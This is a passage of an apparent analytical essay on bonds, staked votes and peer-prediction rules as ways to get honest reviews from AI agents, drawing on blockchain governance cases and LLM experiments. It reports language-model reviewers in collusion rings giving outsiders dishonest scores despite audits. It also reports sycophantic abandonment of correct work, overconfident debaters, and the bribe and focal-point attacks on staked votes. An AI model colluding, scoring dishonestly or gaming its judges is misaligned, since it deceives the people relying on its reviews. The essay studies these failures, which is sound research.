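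A team could plant a flaw in one change out of ten and pay $50 for each one that a reviewer catches, or plant one in a hundred and pay $500. Either way it spends an average of $5 per change, which equals the cost of the check. The planted flaws also reveal what share of known errors the reviewers miss, which the team couldn't learn from genuine proposals until much later. They must look like real mistakes, because a language model that learned to recognize them could collect every reward without reviewing anything else. The team also needs to be very sure of removing each planted flaw before the merge.

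Attention challenges are harder to adapt to code review. A validator can prove that it reran a computation by producing the right output, but a reviewer who says a change "looks safe" has no similar way to prove that it thought about the change.

Recourse, a system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, makes the operator of an AI agent post a bond before the agent may take actions such as deleting rows from a database. If the deletion goes wrong, software first restores what it can. The bond then pays for the remaining damage if the claim survives a challenge period. In the authors' simulations, losses rose from 3,782 units in the normal case to 18,853 when nobody challenged inflated claims. Recourse doesn't pay anyone to look for such claims, which is a serious gap when claims are too small for anyone to find them worth checking.

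### Spam on the Cosmos Hub

The Cosmos Hub, a blockchain whose token holders vote on how to run it, has required bonds on proposals for years. A proposal reaches a vote only after its supporters have deposited a minimum amount of the ATOM token. Cosmos refunds the deposit whether the proposal passes or fails, but destroys it if voters veto the proposal or the deposit never reaches the minimum. A veto is a separate choice on the ballot, which Cosmos reserves for spam, harm to minority interests and violations of its rules. An unpopular proposal therefore costs its author nothing, as with the refunds for reasonable losers described above.

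The size of the deposit has been disputed. Kunze Küllmer and Hart proposed cutting it from 512 ATOM, then about $10,000, to 64 ATOM, or about $1,300, and listed easier spam as a risk. In December 2022, token holders approved an increase from 64 to 250 ATOM (voting record, Cosmos Hub 2022).

Spam proposals continued on the Cosmos Hub in 2024. In February, *raise the Governance `MinDeposit` to 500 ATOMs* (2024) counted 16 vetoed spam proposals among the latest 50. Later that year, Citadel One's *Increase Deposit Amount for Cosmos Hub governance to 500 $ATOM* counted 49 spam proposals since January. Voters had vetoed all 49, and the spammers had lost more than 12,000 ATOM, worth roughly $50,000 at the price Citadel One quoted.

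Spammers paid the large deposit to advertise malicious links. Informal Systems, a company that develops Cosmos software, explained that wallets and other websites display proposals automatically, so a link in a proposal reaches a lot of people. It didn't matter to the spammers that voters would reject the proposal, because people would see the link before the vote ended.

*Require an Initial Deposit Upon Proposal Submission* found two addresses that had filed 106 proposals in a week without significant deposits. It suggested requiring part of the deposit at submission. One participant in Citadel One's thread preferred to hide spam from users, and doubted that spam had fallen in periods when the deposit was worth more in dollars. Hiding spam seems the better approach, because hiding the link removes the spammer's gain, while a higher deposit only changes how much the spammer pays for it.

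Token holders nonetheless doubled the deposit to 500 ATOM in December 2024, with 92.62% in favor (Cosmos Hub, 2024). Opponents said this would shut out small holders, and one wrote that they could never easily afford $1,000 for a proposal. Cosmos lets several people contribute to one deposit. Pooling would also help reviewers with small budgets object to code changes, but they would still expect to lose money on a warning with a low probability of being right. Five reviewers who shared the bond and the checking cost for the 20% warning would expect to lose $15 each, instead of one losing $75.

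The refund also depends on voters using the veto as intended. Another participant in the thread alleged that validators had vetoed proposals because of personal conflicts, poor writing or bribes. If that's true, validators can make people they dislike forfeit a bond that was meant to penalize only spammers.

### Staking on what will pass

DAOstack, a platform for decentralized organizations, used stakes to decide which proposals could pass under an easier voting rule. Anyone could stake DAOstack's GEN token on whether a proposal would pass. If a large enough share of the stakes was on it passing, DAOstack "boosted" the proposal, which could then pass with a majority of the votes cast. Other proposals needed support from more than half of the organization's total voting power, which is hard to reach when few members vote.

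*A Scalable Voting System*, an early study of 22 organizations with 6,000 users, found that the mechanism seemed to work as expected. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó, 2025) covered the platform's whole life, until its last users left in 2023. It found that 97% of boosted proposals passed, and that 76% of the proposals that passed had been boosted.

These numbers are weaker evidence for staking than they appear. Combining them with the 48% pass rate for unboosted proposals gives an overall pass rate of about 78%, so a staker who backed every proposal would usually have won. Boosting also made a proposal easier to pass, which helped the prediction come true. And stakers were predicting whether a proposal would pass, which it could do without being a good idea.

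The more damaging finding is that 83% of the stakes came from members betting on their own organization's proposals, and nearly a third of proposals received stakes from their own creators. DAOstack's designers had expected outsiders to study proposals and bet on them for profit. Davó concludes that the rewards were too small to attract independent predictors, and that staking had become a way for wealthier members to speed up their own proposals. The mechanism did let organizations function even though, on average, only 8% of members voted on a proposal.

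There is less evidence on token-curated registries. ConsenSys' *TCR Owner's Manual* accompanied software meant to let anyone set one up, but Saps (2019) still called them mostly theoretical in *Token Curated Registry Part 2*. *Reputable List Curation from Decentralized Voting* (Crites, Maller and colleagues, 2020) noted that some were in use, but that existing designs lacked strong or provable guarantees of security and privacy. None of these sources shows whether deposits produced better lists.

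### AI agents with something to forfeit

Some recent designs apply bonds to AI agents in disputes whose answer a computer can check. *EigenAI* (2026) treats a model's output as tentative during a challenge period, and a committee of verifiers settles a full challenge by running the model again under identical conditions. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a challenger posts a bond and the two sides narrow their disagreement to a layer of the model, then to a single matrix multiplication. Both designs can catch an operator who secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but they can't catch bad judgement. If a model approves a dangerous code change, it will approve it again when a verifier reruns it, so the challenge fails.

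Recourse also relies on records that a computer can check. In simulations, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that only authorized actions and repaired what it could. The gain came from paying for damage and allowing fewer risky actions, not from better decisions by the agents. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule did equally well.

Any design for settling disputes about quality needs a judge. In *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), a language model decides whether to accept each piece of evidence that traders submit. Anyone who disagrees with a ruling can bid a stake in an auction for the right to challenge it. The winner writes a counterargument, and the model rules again. If the model reverses its ruling, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

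Hossain and colleagues argue that a trader who knows the model is wrong can expect to profit from disputing. But by the formula above, with a stake of $100, a reward of $10 and checking that costs nothing, the trader needs a 91% chance of changing the model's ruling, unless it also holds a bet in the market that would gain from the change. Competition in the auction pushes the stake up, which raises the required chance further. Hossain and colleagues prove results about the market but report no experiment on whether disputes improve the rulings.

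Other designs assume the answer to the question that matters most here:

- *AgentCity* (2026) takes stakes from agents that fail at their tasks, and calculates how large a stake must be from the chance of detection. It assumes that a language-model judge detects manipulated work 50% of the time. In the simplest case, where an agent keeps its gain even if caught, the stake must then be at least twice the gain. If the judge really detects 10%, it must be ten times the gain.
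- *TRUST* (2025) penalizes human auditors of AI reasoning for incorrect votes, more often if their reputation is low. It leaves language-model auditors out of its analysis of incentives on the grounds that their work is verifiable and they are therefore always correct.
- *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes taking collateral from contributors to AI benchmarks for malicious tests or for "systematic deviation from consensus". A reviewer who keeps noticing a real problem that everyone else misses would fit the second description.

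*Agent Hunt* (2026) used deposits with real agents. Four language-model agents competed to translate mathematics into a form that a computer can check. To reserve a theorem for up to 24 hours, an agent paid a deposit of 10% of the theorem's bounty in simulated dollars. This discourages agents from claiming work they won't finish, but it doesn't require them to stake anything on their opinions of other agents' work.

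*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to a penalty on AI reviewers. In it, language models played authors and reviewers at simulated conferences. Each conference had fifty agents, and ten of them belonged to two rings whose members could help one another. A reviewer that gave a dishonest score had a 1% chance of being audited and barred from submitting papers for two rounds.

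Many gave dishonest scores anyway. Under two sets of submission rules, ring members using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash marked down outsiders' papers in 75% and 80% of their opportunities, compared with 12% and 20% for other reviewers. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the rates were about 31% and 12%. Even when Li and colleagues told DeepSeek's ring members to count only their own papers, they still marked down outsiders' papers 39% of the time.

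The penalty for each dishonest review was tiny, equivalent on average to losing a fiftieth of one round's submissions. Li and colleagues never varied it, so the results can't show how much dishonesty it prevented or what a larger penalty would do. Each agent chose between an honest score and a lower one that the simulation offered, so the experiment measured honesty, not skill at reviewing.

For language models, it may be possible to limit the damage from careless objections without requiring a bond. Part of the damage comes from agents that give in too easily and rewrite correct work. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had agents write down their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence before they read a user's complaint. Despite the title, the agents did not stake anything on their claims.

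In one test of code patch review, five Gemini models without a written record wrongly abandoned correct work in 9% to 28% of cases after mistaken criticism. When they wrote the record before reading the criticism, no model did so in more than 0.23% of cases. Writing it afterward helped very little, and telling agents to stand firm made them reject valid criticism too. In a small test on professional reports, however, the strongest model's rate of wrongly abandoning correct work rose from 0% to 6.7% with the record. The method requires no bond for objections, so a reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance of data loss can still report it.

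## Settling a stake when no outcome can be observed

A bond can't be transferred until somebody decides who was right. A log of reversed changes can show whether a merged code change was safe, but many decisions that teams give to AI agents leave no such record. For example, no later event will show whether a reviewer's criticism was fair, or whether a plan that worked was wise or just lucky.

When no outcome can be observed, someone has to judge who wins the stake, and the judge's mistakes limit how well the stake rewards being right. Suppose an objector gains $50 if it wins a dispute and loses its $100 bond if it doesn't. An objector that is right 90% of the time expects to gain $35 per dispute if the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the objector's, the same objector wins 58% of its disputes and expects to lose $13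 on each. Doubling both amounts would only double the expected loss. The objector would do better to stay silent or to learn which objections the judge tends to accept.

### Paying voters to agree

A staked vote replaces the single judge with a group. Each voter puts up a stake, gains if it votes with the majority and loses if it doesn't. Nobody checks the majority's answer against anything else. The design relies on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, the answers people settle on when they need to match one another but can't talk. A voter that expects the others to vote honestly also expects to gain by voting honestly itself.

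But the truth is only one possible focal point. Suppose a voter is 80% sure that B's review was unfair, but sees a 70% chance that most voters will call it fair because B is the senior reviewer. To get paid, it should vote "fair". If the others reason the same way, they will all collect a reward for an answer that most of them don't believe. An earlier verdict or the known opinion of the largest voter could have the same effect.

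Language models may agree on a wrong answer without any such cue. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) tested groups of models on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. On a disguised version of the puzzle, the groups reached near-total agreement, mostly on wrong answers. On the classic version, models that reason before answering agreed almost as often when they couldn't see one another's answers as when they could. A staked vote would pay models for a mistake they all shared.

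UMA, a blockchain service that settles questions for other platforms, adds a staked vote to the usual sequence of bond and challenge. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of answers. People who have staked UMA's token vote on these disputes, and their votes are weighted by how many tokens they have staked. According to UMA's documentation, voters submit secret votes during one 24-hour period and reveal them during the next, so they can't copy early votes.

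According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a vote produces a result only if at least 5 million tokens take part and 65% of all staked tokens agree. Otherwise the question rolls over to another round, and UMA eventually deletes it. Anyone with more than 35% of the staked tokens can therefore block a result by not voting.

Kleros, another blockchain service, uses juries instead of a vote of all stakers. It draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and those who stake more are more likely to be drawn. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee and take tokens from those who don't. The losing side can pay to appeal to a larger jury, so most cases need only a few people's time, but jurors are still paid for matching one another.

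Reality.eth is designed to avoid a vote. Anyone can answer a question by posting a bond, and anyone can replace that answer by posting at least twice as much. The last answer stands if nobody replaces it in time. Suppose A says a review was fair and posts $10, B says it was unfair and posts $20, A returns with $40, and B returns with $80. If A gives up, B recovers its $100 and takes A's $50, ignoring fees. Correcting an obvious lie is cheap, but a long dispute soon becomes too expensive for most people, since the eleventh bond in this example would be $10,240.

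If doubling bonds were the only mechanism, the richer side could always win, so Reality.eth lets people pay a fee to send the question to an arbitrator, such as Kleros. The bonds reduce how often an arbitrator is needed, but a good one is still necessary. Reality.eth's *White paper* warns that users can offer a high reward for a question and then collect it by answering the question themselves. An AI agent that chose questions by the size of the reward could waste a lot of effort on these.

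### A bribe that costs nothing

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes a way to corrupt a staked vote for free, an idea he credits to Andrew Miller. Suppose a code change is unsafe, and each voter earns $10 for voting with the majority. An attacker who wants the verdict "safe" makes a binding promise that if "safe" loses, everyone who voted for it will receive $11. If "safe" wins, the attacker pays nothing.

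| A voter's choice | Payment if most others vote "unsafe" | Payment if most others vote "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "unsafe" | $10 | $0 |
| Vote "safe", no bribe on offer | $0 | $10 |
| Vote "safe", bribe on offer | $11 | $10 |

The bribe makes voting "safe" pay more, whatever the others do. Even a voter who is certain that the attack will fail earns an extra dollar by joining it. If everyone votes "safe" as a result, "safe" wins and the attacker owes nothing.

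The attacker does need to convince voters that it could pay. With 101 voters, at most 50 can vote "safe" and still lose, so the attacker needs $550. Secret ballots like UMA's don't prevent the attack, because voters reveal their choices before the attacker has to pay.

The simplest repair Buterin considers is to make each voter post a large deposit and lose more of it when the vote is close. If voters on the losing side can lose $1,000, the attacker has to offer each voter more than $1,010 and needs about $50,000 for the offer to be believable. A successful attack still costs nothing, but fewer people can attempt it. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin accepts that a large enough attacker can still exploit systems of this kind.

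Voters could also cooperate against the attacker by having 51% vote "unsafe" and 49% vote "safe". The correct answer, "unsafe", would then win, and the minority would collect the bribe. But this plan tends to collapse because each member of the majority would earn more by switching sides.

Buterin points out that proof of work, the system that secures Bitcoin, has the same weakness in theory but has survived. One possible reason is that enough participants care about more than the next payment. That reason is less reassuring when the group consists of AI agents trained to maximize their payouts.

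### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, UMA's token holders settled a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The contract had more than $7 million in trading volume. According to Cryptonewz (2025), anyone could propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond.

Between March 24 and 25, the price of "yes" rose from 9 cents to a dollar, and the market settled as "yes" with almost a week left to run, even though there was no official agreement. Someone who had bought "yes" at 9 cents received a dollar, but the prediction was wrong because the two countries did not sign a deal until April 30, after the deadline.

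Many users blamed a single large holder of UMA tokens. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats this accusation from the news account Wu Blockchain. According to a widely shared version, the holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about 25% of the votes. Even if that is true, other voters must have supported the same answer, because 25% isn't a majority.

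Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a Polymarket user called Tenadome, who offered a different explanation. According to Tenadome, the voters were the same large holders who vote in every dispute, they don't trade on Polymarket, and they ignored a clarification of the question because they wanted their rewards and feared a penalty. If so, a wrong answer became the focal point without any bribe, and its voters didn't need a bet on the outcome to choose it.

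The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Either way, a voter who knew there was no deal but expected "yes" to win would have lost tokens by voting "no".

Polymarket told users that the market had settled too soon and promised clearer rules, but it denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds. After the dispute, in August 2025, UMA began accepting proposed answers to Polymarket's questions only from a list of experienced users, although anyone can still dispute those answers. UMA also raised the share of staked tokens that must agree, but its documentation doesn't make clear whether this came before or after the dispute. The list should reduce careless proposals, and the higher threshold makes it harder for a small group to win a vote. Neither change helps much if most voters expect one another to choose the wrong answer.

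UMA's stated defence against corruption has the same gap. An older version of UMA's documentation sets the goal that corrupting a vote should always cost more than the attacker could earn from it. That could deter an attacker who must buy enough tokens to win, but it doesn't deal with voters who already hold the tokens, or with a bribe that the attacker promises but never has to pay.

In some disputes, voters can know exactly what happened and still not know how to vote, because the question is ambiguous. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform before the end of the year. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether this counted as a launch. A team that asks its agents to settle whether a review was "fair" will often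 have this problem unless it first writes down what "fair" means.

### Paying for what a report reveals

Peer prediction is another way to reward honesty without checking the answer. It pays people for how much their reports reveal about other people's reports. This is meant to work because two reviewers who both read the same code will tend to notice the same flaws, so an honest report from one helps predict the other's.

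Paying reviewers for simple agreement doesn't work. Suppose 80% of changes are safe, and each reviewer judges a change correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two reviewers each earn $1 when their verdicts match. If both report honestly, they will agree on 82% of changes and earn an average of 82 cents each per change. If both always say "safe" without opening the file, they each earn $1 per change.

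The mechanism can pay more when reviewers agree on a rarer answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes one such rule, the Peer Truth Serum, which divides the payment for a match by the answer's past frequency. Honest reviewers in this example would say "safe" 74% of the time and "unsafe" 26% of the time, so a match on "safe" pays $1.35 and a match on "unsafe" pays $3.85.

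When one reviewer finds a flaw, there is a 65% chance that the other found it too. Reporting "unsafe" therefore earns $2.51 on average, compared with 47 cents for "safe". Honest reviewers average $1.53 across all changes, more than always saying "safe" would earn. But if both always say "unsafe", they earn $3.85 every time. That payment shrinks only as the operator updates its record of how common that answer is, so uninformative agreement can be profitable, at least for a while.

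The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks the group itself how common each answer will be. Everyone gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Each person also receives a prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

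Suppose ten agents judge whether a plan was sound. Four say it was flawed and predict that 30% of the group will say so. The other six say it was sound and predict that 10% will call it flawed.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40% | 15.5% | +0.947 | −0.023 | +0.924 |
| Sound | 60% | 81.4% | −0.305 | −0.311 | −0.616 |

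The minority wins because its answer was more common than the group predicted. An agent that has noticed a flaw should expect this, because its own observation is evidence that others noticed the flaw too, and agents that missed it will underestimate how many did. In theory, answering honestly is therefore each agent's best choice if the others are honest, the group is large and its members start from the same assumptions.

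Uninformative agreement no longer earns a profit. If all ten agents say "sound" and predict that everyone will, they all score zero. But they aren't penalized either, and a group that already does this has no reason to change. Another weakness, which Mytsyk and colleagues point out, is that the scores stay the same if every agent reports the opposite of what it believes and adjusts its predictions to match.

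A group can also use the same information to choose an answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule would pick "flawed" here, although six of the ten agents disagree. With people, the rule sometimes picks a correct answer that only a minority gave. But *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that it did no better than an ordinary majority vote among language models, and suggests that models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects. The Wason results point to another possible problem, since there may be no correct minority when nearly every model gives the same wrong answer.

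### Peer prediction with language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used a payment rule under which constant answers earn nothing. Three models with about 7 billion parameters each judged whether another model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, the researchers split a batch of answers into two halves and counted how often the judges agreed and disagreed in each. They then calculated a determinant for each half:

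(both say right × both say wrong) − (only the first says right × only the second says right)

The payment is the product of the two determinants. Suppose each half has four answers, and the judges agree that two are right and two are wrong. Each determinant is 4, so the payment is 16. If a judge always says "right", both determinants and the payment are zero. However, a judge that reverses all its verdicts makes each determinant −4 and still earns 16.

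After ten rounds of adjustment, the judges' majority vote was more accurate than any of them had been alone:

| Test | Majority vote before (%) | Best single judge before (%) | Majority vote after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.18 | 90.43 | 91.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.68 | 82.91 | 87.01 |
| MMLU | 50.75 | 62.72 | 70.73 |
| GPQA | 9.15 | 17.41 | 22.54 |

The gain over the best single judge ranged from 1.4 to 8 points. The GPQA result is less impressive because guessing among its four options would score 25%. The method adjusted the probabilities of the models' answers by formula, without changing the models' weights, so it is better evidence for a way of reconciling opinions than for models responding to an incentive. The proof that honest reporting is a judge's best strategy assumes that the judges' reports are independent given the true answer, which is often false for language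 models.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) extends peer prediction to long written answers. It uses a small "expert" model that does not have to judge which answer is right. The expert estimates how likely participant B's answer is, first without seeing participant A's answer and then after reading it. A earns the change in log probability, so if reading A's answer doubles the expert's probability for B's answer, A scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

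In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet this method worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers directly. The payoffs changed what the model said, unlike in Luo and colleagues' betting experiments.

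The smaller expert worked better in one comparison. The correlation between a participant's score and whether its answer was correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

When at least half of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A much smaller expert made this error less often, but was still unreliable when three of the four were deceptive. The method worked best in subjects with clear answers. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Whether a review was fair seems closer to a humanities question than to a mathematical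 one.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train models not to give in to users. For each true-or-false question, a model saw a user's opinion and produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The serum scored the 64 responses against one another, and training favoured those with higher scores. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%.

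That was the best case among five small models, and three of the others showed little change on these questions. Ordinary training on examples with known answers cut the first model's changed answers to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation. The serum therefore makes most sense when nobody knows the answers.

It's also unclear whether the theory explains the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions, which should give a model no reason to change its answers, worked nearly as well. A variant of the serum with a stronger guarantee of honesty for small groups didn't significantly reduce the problem, while the Peer Truth Serum did despite its weaker guarantee. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect the improvement comes from the extra reward for rare answers, but they trained each version only once.

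### Language models as the judge

A team could also let language models settle the stakes directly. Kota's thesis at Yale tested this on 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi, all with known outcomes. The three models were GPT-5 Nano (which the results tables call GPT-4o), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, none of them among today's strongest. The models had no stake in the answer, and each received the same search results and answered yes or no with a confidence rating.

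When the models answered independently, a majority vote was right 82.93% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.43% of the time. The best single model, DeepSeek, scored 82.42%. The weighted vote got about 12 more of the 1,189 questions right than DeepSeek did, and Kota reports no statistical test of that difference. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote should have reached about 91%, but the models often failed on the same questions.

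One question was whether the S&P 500 would pass 6,699.99 during a set period. It did, but the search results contained only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no" because they found no report of it. A staked vote would have rewarded all three. The models also could not answer that the evidence was insufficient. UMA's AI resolver can answer "too early", which would have been a good answer for the minerals market on March 25.

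In a separate run, the models could revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning. Accuracy was only 76.11%, which Kota attributes to confident models talking others out of correct answers. The thesis's figures don't support this explanation, because the models changed 88 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, far too few to explain a drop of seven points.

Most of the gap existed before any discussion. In the deliberation run, all three models agreed in the first round on 1,002 questions and were right on 80.24% of them. In the independent run, they agreed on 978 and were right on 88.34%. Kota describes the first round as identical to the independent design, so something else probably differed between the runs. The experiment is weak evidence that deliberation does harm, but it gives no sign that deliberation helps.

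The more useful result concerns when to ask a person. Kota sorted the independent answers by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91:

| Models' answers | Questions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42 |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82 |

Sending only the split cases to people would miss most of the errors, because the models were unanimous in about 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors. Kota therefore proposes settling a question automatically only when the models are unanimous and confident. That leaves about 12 errors among the 563 automatic decisions, but people must handle the other 626 questions. Kota chose the confidence cutoff and measured its accuracy on the same questions, so it may do less well on new ones.

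Kalshi's questions are easier to settle than most disputes about quality, because they come with written criteria and usually a public record. Even so, the weighted vote was right on only 58% of questions about companies, compared with 93% of those about sports. A team that used models to judge whether reviews were fair would need to measure the models' accuracy on that task. It could do so by having people judge a random sample of cases, including some on which every model confidently agreed.

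## Whether a stake changes what a language model says

A stake can improve an agent's opinion only if the prospect of winning or losing affects what the agent says. A language model might respond to a stake in its prompt, or its developers might use wins and losses to train it.

### Betting with pretend money

Todasco's LLMCoin experiment tests the first possibility. Three models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether six others would correctly answer each of 100 questions, such as whether 443 is prime. The predictors saw each question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. Four of the answering models got 90 to 97 questions right, while Claude 3 Haiku got 38 and Gemma 2 2B got 22.

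Each predictor did three runs with bets and three without, for a total of 18 runs of 600 predictions each. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each round the predictor found out which answers had been correct. In the betting runs, the predictor started with a million coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction at even odds. Its total stakes in a round couldn't exceed its balance.

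| Round | Correct without bets (%) | Correct with bets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| 3 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| All | 79.1 | 81.5 |

Predictors improved by 12.0 points over the four rounds with bets and by 2.9 without (p = .011). This is stronger evidence than the overall difference, which could be due to chance. But the betting runs scored 4.1 points lower in the first round, which accounts for almost half of the gap in improvement. That round is also the only one that shows the effect of the betting instructions alone, because the predictors had no results to learn from yet.

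The bettors learned roughly to bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones. They predicted success for the strong models about 98% of the time and for the weak ones about 31% of the time, compared with 48% for the weak ones in the runs without bets. A predictor that always followed this simple rule would have scored 86.2%, more than either group of predictors averaged.

Todasco suggests that a shrinking balance may draw a model's attention to its mistakes more than a list of wrong predictions does. That is plausible, but the prompts also differed in role and goal, since one addressed a "careful forecaster" and the other an "expert gambler" who hoped to get rich. Each group also had only nine runs, so one odd run can affect the result. In one run without bets, Mistral predicted that DeepSeek R1 would get 37 questions right, when it got 97. Without that run, the overall difference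 falls from 2.4 points to 1.5.

The first section noted that larger bets were right more often. The full figures are:

| Coins staked | Bets | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0 |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1 |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8 |

Part of this pattern comes from the predictors getting richer as they got more accurate. Their average balance grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million before the last round, so the average stake they could afford rose from about 6,700 to 28,700. Bets of 10,001 to 40,000 coins were right 89.1% of the time, barely above the rate for all bets in the last round. The largest bets are harder to explain this way because they were right more often than even the strong models' average of 94%. They probably reflected something about the individual questions.

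It isn't clear why the models varied their stakes. At even odds, a bettor that is right with probability p expects to gain 2p − 1 coins for each coin it stakes. To maximize its expected balance, it should stake as much as possible whenever p is above 50%. Staking the maximum of 100,000 coins on all 150 predictions in a round would have taken 15 million coins, more than any model had. But a model could have staked 100,000 on each of its most confident predictions until its coins ran low, and one coin on each of the others. Given the average balances, this strategy would have produced about 850 maximum bets over the nine runs. The models placed only 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more.

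A bettor seeking steady growth would vary its stakes, as under the Kelly rule, and so would a model imitating how people gamble. In either case, the stake works like a confidence rating expressed in coins. To test whether the bet adds anything, an experiment would need a third group that states probabilities and receives a score after each round.

### Bets that nobody pays

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, also asked models to bet but never settled the bets. Ten models available in early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debated policy questions in pairs. After each of its three speeches, a model wrote a "bet" from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The prompt encouraged it to think of the number as dollars.

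| Debate | Average first bet | Average last bet | Both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% of debates |
| Between copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Between copies, bets shown to both | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| Between copies told that each had a 50% chance | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |

Two opponents can't both have a 75% chance of winning, so the result doesn't depend on who judged the debates. This is useful because the AI judges Prasad and Nguyen tried often disagreed with one another and sometimes contradicted their own earlier verdicts.

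No one collected on the bets, but the debaters' overconfidence would have led to large losses if they had. If both debaters claim 83.3% and one of them wins, their average squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.25 if both say 50%. The study therefore shows that calling a number a bet doesn't make a model cautious, but it can't show whether the word "bet" had any effect, because no group gave an ordinary probability instead.

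Telling the models the odds helped more. It lowered the average first bet to exactly 50, although bets still rose by 7 points during the debate. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model to think about why its opponent might win, and confidence rose only from 67.0 to 70.1.

Overconfidence makes a bond less effective, because a bond deters only reviewers that realize objecting would lose them money on average. With the $100 bond, $50 reward and $5 checking cost from the code-review example, a reviewer should object only if it has at least a 70% chance of winning. A reviewer that correctly puts its chance at 50%, then talks itself up to 83%, will object anyway and lose $30 on average.

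These models are old, but two more recent studies have similar results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in one presented as the user's. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models see an answer they gave earlier and rate how likely it is to be right. Neither study involves a debate, so newer models may not become more confident as they argue.

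### Tips, threats and penalties

The simplest stake in a prompt is a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested promised tips of $1 to $1,000 on ChatGPT and Llama 2. The tests began in December 2023, after a social media post claimed that chatbots respond better when offered a tip.

The experiment by Belotti and colleagues was much larger, used newer models and found no effect of promised payment. They offered 23 models $0.50 for each correct answer in eight tasks, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudokus and counting the zeros in a table. Accuracy was 68.6% with the offer and 68.1% when the prompt said there was no payment. A few tasks left little room for improvement, such as addition, which every model did perfectly. But the models could have done much better on the Sudokus and on counting zeros, where average accuracy with a neutral prompt was only 25% and 27%.

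Belotti and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model has no effort to hold back, because each question sets off a fixed process. This seems too strong. A reasoning model can write a longer or shorter chain of thought before it answers, and Zhou and Ackerman, whose contest the first section described, got better work by urging models to do well. Belotti and colleagues also capped each response, including the reasoning, at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which limited how much extra work a model could do.

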